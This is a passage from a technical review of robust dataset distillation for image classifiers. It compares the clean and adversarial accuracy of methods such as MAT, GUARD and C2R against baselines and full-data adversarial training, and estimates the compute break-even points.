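The network gains more than four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses as the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but less than half a point as the weight rises from 3 to 5. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, robust accuracy rises from 91.09% to 95.65% over the same range of weights, while clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MNIST shows less of a trade-off because it is an easier task.

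### Whether real images force a trade-off

The stripes in the toy example are so narrow that the attacker can move a point from one class into another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real images of different classes are also this close together. For each image, they found the closest image of a different class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value.

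| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

They left out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. Test images were at least as far from training images of other classes.

If any two possible images from different classes are more than twice the attack budget apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attacked image stays within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from every other, so its label doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

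This argument is weakest where it generalizes from the images in a dataset to all possible images. Two images count as 0.212 apart if a single pixel value differs by that much, so with thousands of pixel values the test is easy to pass. Data from the construction of Tsipras and colleagues would pass it too, even though no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate on new data from that distribution. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features, even the closest pair from opposite classes would differ by about 4 in some feature, more than sixty times the attack budget of 0.06. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only actual images and do not guarantee perfect results on the whole distribution.

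Their experiments are better evidence that training methods are partly responsible. Networks trained with TRADES and other robust methods did much better on training images than on test images, with and without an attack. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of these methods and improved both clean and robust test accuracy. At least part of the clean accuracy usually lost in robust training is therefore avoidable loss.

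Even if a good classifier exists, ordinary training on a few hundred distilled images still has to find it, and neither theory shows whether it can.

### Each robust method against its own baseline

The table compares each robust distillation method with the ordinary method it modifies, to show the effect on clean accuracy. MAT modifies ATT by matching smoothed, adversarially trained experts instead of ordinary ones, and GUARD adds a curvature penalty to SRe2L. The MAT figures come from Lai and colleagues, and the GUARD figures come from Xue and colleagues. Each accuracy cell gives the baseline first, then the robust method. The last column gives the change in boundary error in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

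| Comparison | Dataset and IPC | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT, MAT | CIFAR-10, 10 | PGD, 4/255 | 55.28%, 53.04% | 5.55%, 11.85% | −8.5 |
| ATT, MAT | CIFAR-100, 10 | PGD, 4/255 | 29.50%, 34.21% | 2.26%, 4.53% | +2.4 |
| ATT, MAT | Tiny ImageNet, 50 | PGD, 2/255 | 23.49%, 22.06% | 0.98%, 4.21% | −4.7 |
| SRe2L, GUARD | ImageNette, 10 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 42.42%, 57.93% | 4.99%, 19.69% | +0.8 |
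| SRe2L, GUARD | ImageNette, 50 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 80.15%, 80.86% | 12.91%, 42.47% | −28.9 |
| SRe2L, GUARD | ImageNet-1K, 10 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 21.30%, 27.25% | 0.34%, 3.33% | +3.0 |
| SRe2L, GUARD | ImageNet-1K, 50 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 46.80%, 39.89% | 0.47%, 7.03% | −13.5 |

The attacks and budgets differ too much to rank MAT against GUARD. Robust accuracy rises in every row, but the change in clean accuracy ranges from a loss of 6.9 points to a gain of 15.5.

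MAT on CIFAR-10 and GUARD on ImageNet-1K at 50 IPC show the trade-off that theory predicts. Both lose some clean accuracy, but their boundary error falls by more. On ImageNet-1K, clean error rises by 6.9 points and boundary error falls by 13.5, so accuracy under attack rises by 6.6 points.

Where both accuracies rise, the gain in robust accuracy comes from higher clean accuracy rather than lower boundary error. GUARD's robust accuracy on ImageNette at 10 IPC rises by 14.7 points, but its clean accuracy rises by slightly more, so the attack lowers accuracy by 38 points, compared with 37 for SRe2L. MAT on CIFAR-100 and GUARD on ImageNet-1K at 10 IPC also have more boundary error than their baselines. The robust methods may still have protected these models, since an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy might have lost even more under attack. GUARD on ImageNette keeps a third of its correct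 answers, while SRe2L keeps an eighth. But these results are weak evidence of how robustness and accuracy trade off, because the models also improved for some other reason.

The most favourable case is GUARD on ImageNette at 50 IPC, where robustness at this small budget seems to cost almost no clean accuracy.

ROME and C2R have no undefended version to compare them with. Li and colleagues instead compare C2R with ordinary trajectory matching on six ten-class subsets of ImageNet at 1, 10 and 50 IPC. C2R has higher accuracy under PGD at 2/255 in all 18 cases and lower clean accuracy in 17. The two methods distil data very differently, so robustness may not be the reason for the lower clean accuracy, even though the trade-off looks consistent.

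### When clean and robust accuracy rise together

Weak baselines account for much of the pattern. SRe2L reached only 42.42% on ten easily distinguished classes, which left plenty of room for a different teacher to produce more useful images. At 50 IPC, where SRe2L already reached 80.15%, GUARD added less than a point, and at 100 IPC it lowered clean accuracy from 85.83% to 83.39%. On CIFAR-10, GUARD's gain in clean accuracy over SRe2L also shrinks as the set grows, from 5.8 points at 1 IPC to 4.2 at 10 IPC and 0.1 at 50 IPC. MAT's gains on CIFAR-100 are measured against a version of ATT that scores much lower than its original paper reports.

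Training for robustness could also improve clean accuracy when examples are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy with few training images and lowered it with many. The improvement was clearest on MNIST and weaker on CIFAR-10.

Their construction shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner estimates the weak pattern by averaging $n$ examples, each multiplied by its label. With 10,000 weak features and $\mu=0.03$, the resulting classifier is right about 61% of the time for $n=10$, 81% for $n=100$ and 98% for $n=1{,}000$. The strong feature alone gives 95% regardless of $n$. With fewer than about 480 examples, a classifier that ignores the weak features is therefore more accurate on both clean and attacked inputs. The trade-off begins only when there is enough data to learn the weak features well.

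A distilled set reproduces the full data imperfectly, and these errors could blur faint patterns much as sampling noise does in a random sample. A small set might then lose little by leaving those patterns out. This would explain why GUARD tends to raise clean accuracy with few images and lower it with many, though nobody has tested this directly.

Xue and colleagues describe the curvature penalty as a regularizer, a constraint that discourages a network from fitting accidental details, and suggest that it helps models generalize. They also observe that GUARD's images have more distinct object outlines than SRe2L's.

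Their comparison with a gradient penalty on ImageNette complicates this, because the penalty is also a regularizer but does not raise clean accuracy in the same way.

| Training of the teacher | Clean, 1 IPC | Clean, 10 IPC | Clean, 50 IPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SRe2L) | 27.97% | 42.42% | 80.15% |
| Gradient penalty, range over the strengths tested | 13.72% to 18.75% | 40.31% to 44.82% | 73.12% to 76.46% |
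| Curvature penalty (GUARD) | 37.49% | 57.93% | 80.86% |

The gradient penalty lowers clean accuracy by at least nine points at one image per class, where the shortage of examples should make regularization most useful, and by four to seven points at 50 images per class. A smoother teacher therefore doesn't always produce a more accurate student. Explaining GUARD's gains would require the clean accuracy of each teacher as well as each student. If GUARD's teacher is no more accurate than SRe2L's, the improvement must come from how the images or labels pass on what the teacher has learned.

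### Attack strength, loss weights and set size

On full data, the TRADES weight exchanges clean accuracy for robust accuracy fairly smoothly. The settings of robust distillation methods don't work like this.

Lai and colleagues trained MAT's experts with attack budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. They distilled CIFAR-10 to 10 IPC each time and tested every model at 4/255. Clean and robust accuracy were both noticeably worse with experts trained at 6/255 and 8/255. A trade-off between the two would not explain this on its own, since the loss of clean accuracy should have come with some gain in robustness. Lai and colleagues suggest that strong attacks damage the expert trajectories, which the distilled images then have to reproduce. The limit would then be in the distillation, because an expert's extra robustness doesn't help if training on the synthetic images can't reproduce it.

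Testing only at 4/255 doesn't show whether the stronger experts help at the budgets they were trained at. A set distilled from experts trained at 8/255 might do worse at 4/255 but better at 8/255. The test budget matters because even training an expert directly at 8/255 lowers its clean accuracy in exchange for robustness to perturbations larger than those in the 4/255 test.

C2R has a weight $\eta$ that divides its loss between classification and the contrastive term:

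$$(1-\eta)\,L_{\text{perf}}+\eta\,L_{\text{CRL}}.$$

Li and colleagues found that $\eta=0.4$ works best at 1 and 10 IPC and $\eta=0.6$ at 50 IPC. The contrastive term has two thirds of the classification term's weight at the first setting and one and a half times its weight at the second. Their explanation is that a small set has few image pairs to compare, so the contrastive loss is noisy and can overfit to a few difficult pairs, while a larger set has more varied pairs.

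They chose $\eta$ for its average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, not for its balance between clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy peaks at an intermediate weight and changes little nearby. Beyond the peak, putting more weight on robustness lowers robust accuracy. Like MAT's attack strength, $\eta$ has a best value, but users can't adjust it to choose freely between accuracy and robustness. Plotting clean against robust accuracy for every $\eta$ would show how far one can be traded for the other.

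The number of images per class has a larger effect than either setting. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Method and attack | 1 IPC | 10 IPC | 50 IPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD on ImageNette, AutoAttack at 1/255 | 37.49%, 15.81% | 57.93%, 19.69% | 80.86%, 42.47% |
| C2R on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 2/255 | 35.04%, 21.20% | 48.31%, 18.95% | 64.73%, 22.49% |
| C2R on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 4/255 | 35.04%, 13.36% | 48.31%, 2.31% | 64.73%, 3.56% |
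| MAT on CIFAR-10, PGD at 4/255 | 35.96%, 14.33% | 53.04%, 11.85% | 62.86%, 10.72% |

Larger distilled sets made with the robust methods improve both clean and robust accuracy under the weakest attack. At a perturbation size of 4/255, they raise clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy, so these methods haven't removed the trade-off seen in ordinary distilled sets.

Ordinary networks trained on full datasets show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 image classifiers on ImageNet and finds that an attacker needs smaller perturbations to fool the more accurate ones. On the fitted curve, the perturbation needed at 80% accuracy is roughly half that needed at 70%. The 18 models differ in architecture as well as accuracy, so the curve doesn't show that higher accuracy causes the fragility.

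The loss of clean accuracy from a robust method can also shrink as the distilled set grows. Averaged over the six ImageNet subsets, C2R's clean accuracy is 2.9 points below that of ordinary trajectory matching at 1 IPC, 1.9 points below at 10 IPC and 1.3 points below at 50 IPC. Its lead under PGD at 2/255 is 2.0, 3.2 and 3.2 points at the same set sizes. GUARD shows the opposite trend in clean accuracy, which it tends to raise with few images and lower with many, so there is no general rule yet about which set sizes have the worst trade-off.

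### Full-data adversarial training for scale

Adversarial training on the full dataset gives much better results, as the CIFAR-10 results below show. All use PGD at about 8/255. Tsilivis and colleagues trained the small network in the third row, and the three rows below it come from Zhang and colleagues. The WRN-34-10 is a wide residual network, far larger than the small convolutional network used with C2R.

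| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on C2R's set, 1 IPC | Small convolutional | 35.04% | 4.17% |
| Ordinary training on C2R's set, 50 IPC | Small convolutional | 64.73% | 2.58% |
| Adversarial training, full data | Small convolutional | 58.07% | 31.49% |
| TRADES, $\beta=5$, full data | ResNet-18 | 81.72% | 50.64% |
| Standard adversarial training, full data | WRN-34-10 | 87.30% | 47.04% |
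| TRADES, $\beta=6$, full data | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

The TRADES result for the large network changes little under a longer attack, and accuracy is 56.43% after 1,000 rounds of PGD. These figures date from 2019, and later methods have improved on them with larger networks and additional training images, so the gap to the best robust models is now wider.

Network size explains only part of the difference, since even the small adversarially trained network keeps over 30% accuracy, while models trained on C2R's sets keep less than 5%. That network was also trained on 50,000 real images, up to 5,000 times as many as in the distilled sets, with attacks at the test budget throughout. C2R's set was probably not made for 8/255, so distillation could probably do better at this budget. But even at the smaller budget of 4/255, MAT is far behind adversarial training at 8/255.

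Distilled data is thus still far from the point where a trade-off would be the main limit. TRADES shows that networks trained on CIFAR-10 can combine much higher clean accuracy with much higher robustness than current distilled sets provide, so a better distillation method could improve both.

### How many models must be trained before distillation pays

Robust distillation has a large initial cost and then makes each further model very cheap to train. Let $C_D$ be the cost of making the distilled set, $C_S$ the cost of training one model on it and $C_A$ the cost of adversarially training one model on the full data. Distillation saves time once the number of models $n$ satisfies

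$$n>\frac{C_D}{C_A-C_S}.$$

For MAT on CIFAR-10, training the experts accounts for most of $C_D$. Suppose it needs 200 experts, as many as Cazenavette and colleagues used, each adversarially trained for 50 epochs with seven-step PGD. By the earlier estimates, training the experts takes about 64 GPU hours and distillation less than two, for a total of about 66. Adversarially training one such network for 200 epochs takes about 77 minutes, while training one on 100 distilled images for 500 epochs takes a few seconds. Distillation therefore saves GPU time overall after about 51 models.

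The break-even point of 51 models depends heavily on the assumptions. If 50 epochs of adversarial training are enough for the user's models, as they are for the experts, distillation saves compute only after about 205 models. If MAT worked with 20 experts, distillation would save compute after 7 models trained for 200 epochs each. Faster adversarial training would change little, because it would also speed up training the experts. Zhang and colleagues mention algorithms that make TRADES almost as fast as ordinary training. At that speed, the break-even point would rise from 51 models to about 60.

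The experts are themselves robust, adversarially trained networks, so someone who has trained 200 of them doesn't need a distilled set to get a few more with the same architecture. MAT makes sense mainly for a user who needs many different networks or who receives the distilled set from somebody else.

GUARD needs only one teacher, so it can save time much sooner. On ImageNet-1K, its teacher trains for 50 epochs, and the penalty makes each take about 4.5 times as long, so this training takes as long as about 225 ordinary epochs. Optimizing 50,000 synthetic images (50 per class) for 2,000 iterations adds the equivalent of about 80 more. Training a student for 300 epochs on the distilled set adds about 12. Fifty epochs of adversarial training with seven-step PGD would take as long as 400 ordinary epochs, so GUARD is faster even for the first model. It also needs slightly less memory than adversarial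 training, 3.9 GB against 4.2 GB in the test by Xue and colleagues.

But a user who needs only one model could train GUARD's teacher and use that. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained with a curvature penalty kept 36.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, while GUARD's student, trained on 50 distilled images per class, kept 33.12% at only 1/255.

Li and colleagues report that C2R distils a set faster than SRe2L or ROME. They do not compare it with adversarial training, so one can't work out the number of models for C2R in the same way.

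These numbers measure only training time, not the quality of the trained models. The distilled sets don't provide the robustness of full-data adversarial training, so they don't suit a user who needs it, however many models that user trains. The saving is most useful when a user needs many rough models. Training a thousand small networks would take about 1,280 GPU hours with adversarial training and about 67 with MAT, including the distillation. This could help in searching for robust architectures if the networks that do best on the distilled set also do best after full adversarial training. Training a few dozen architectures both ways would show whether the rankings agree.
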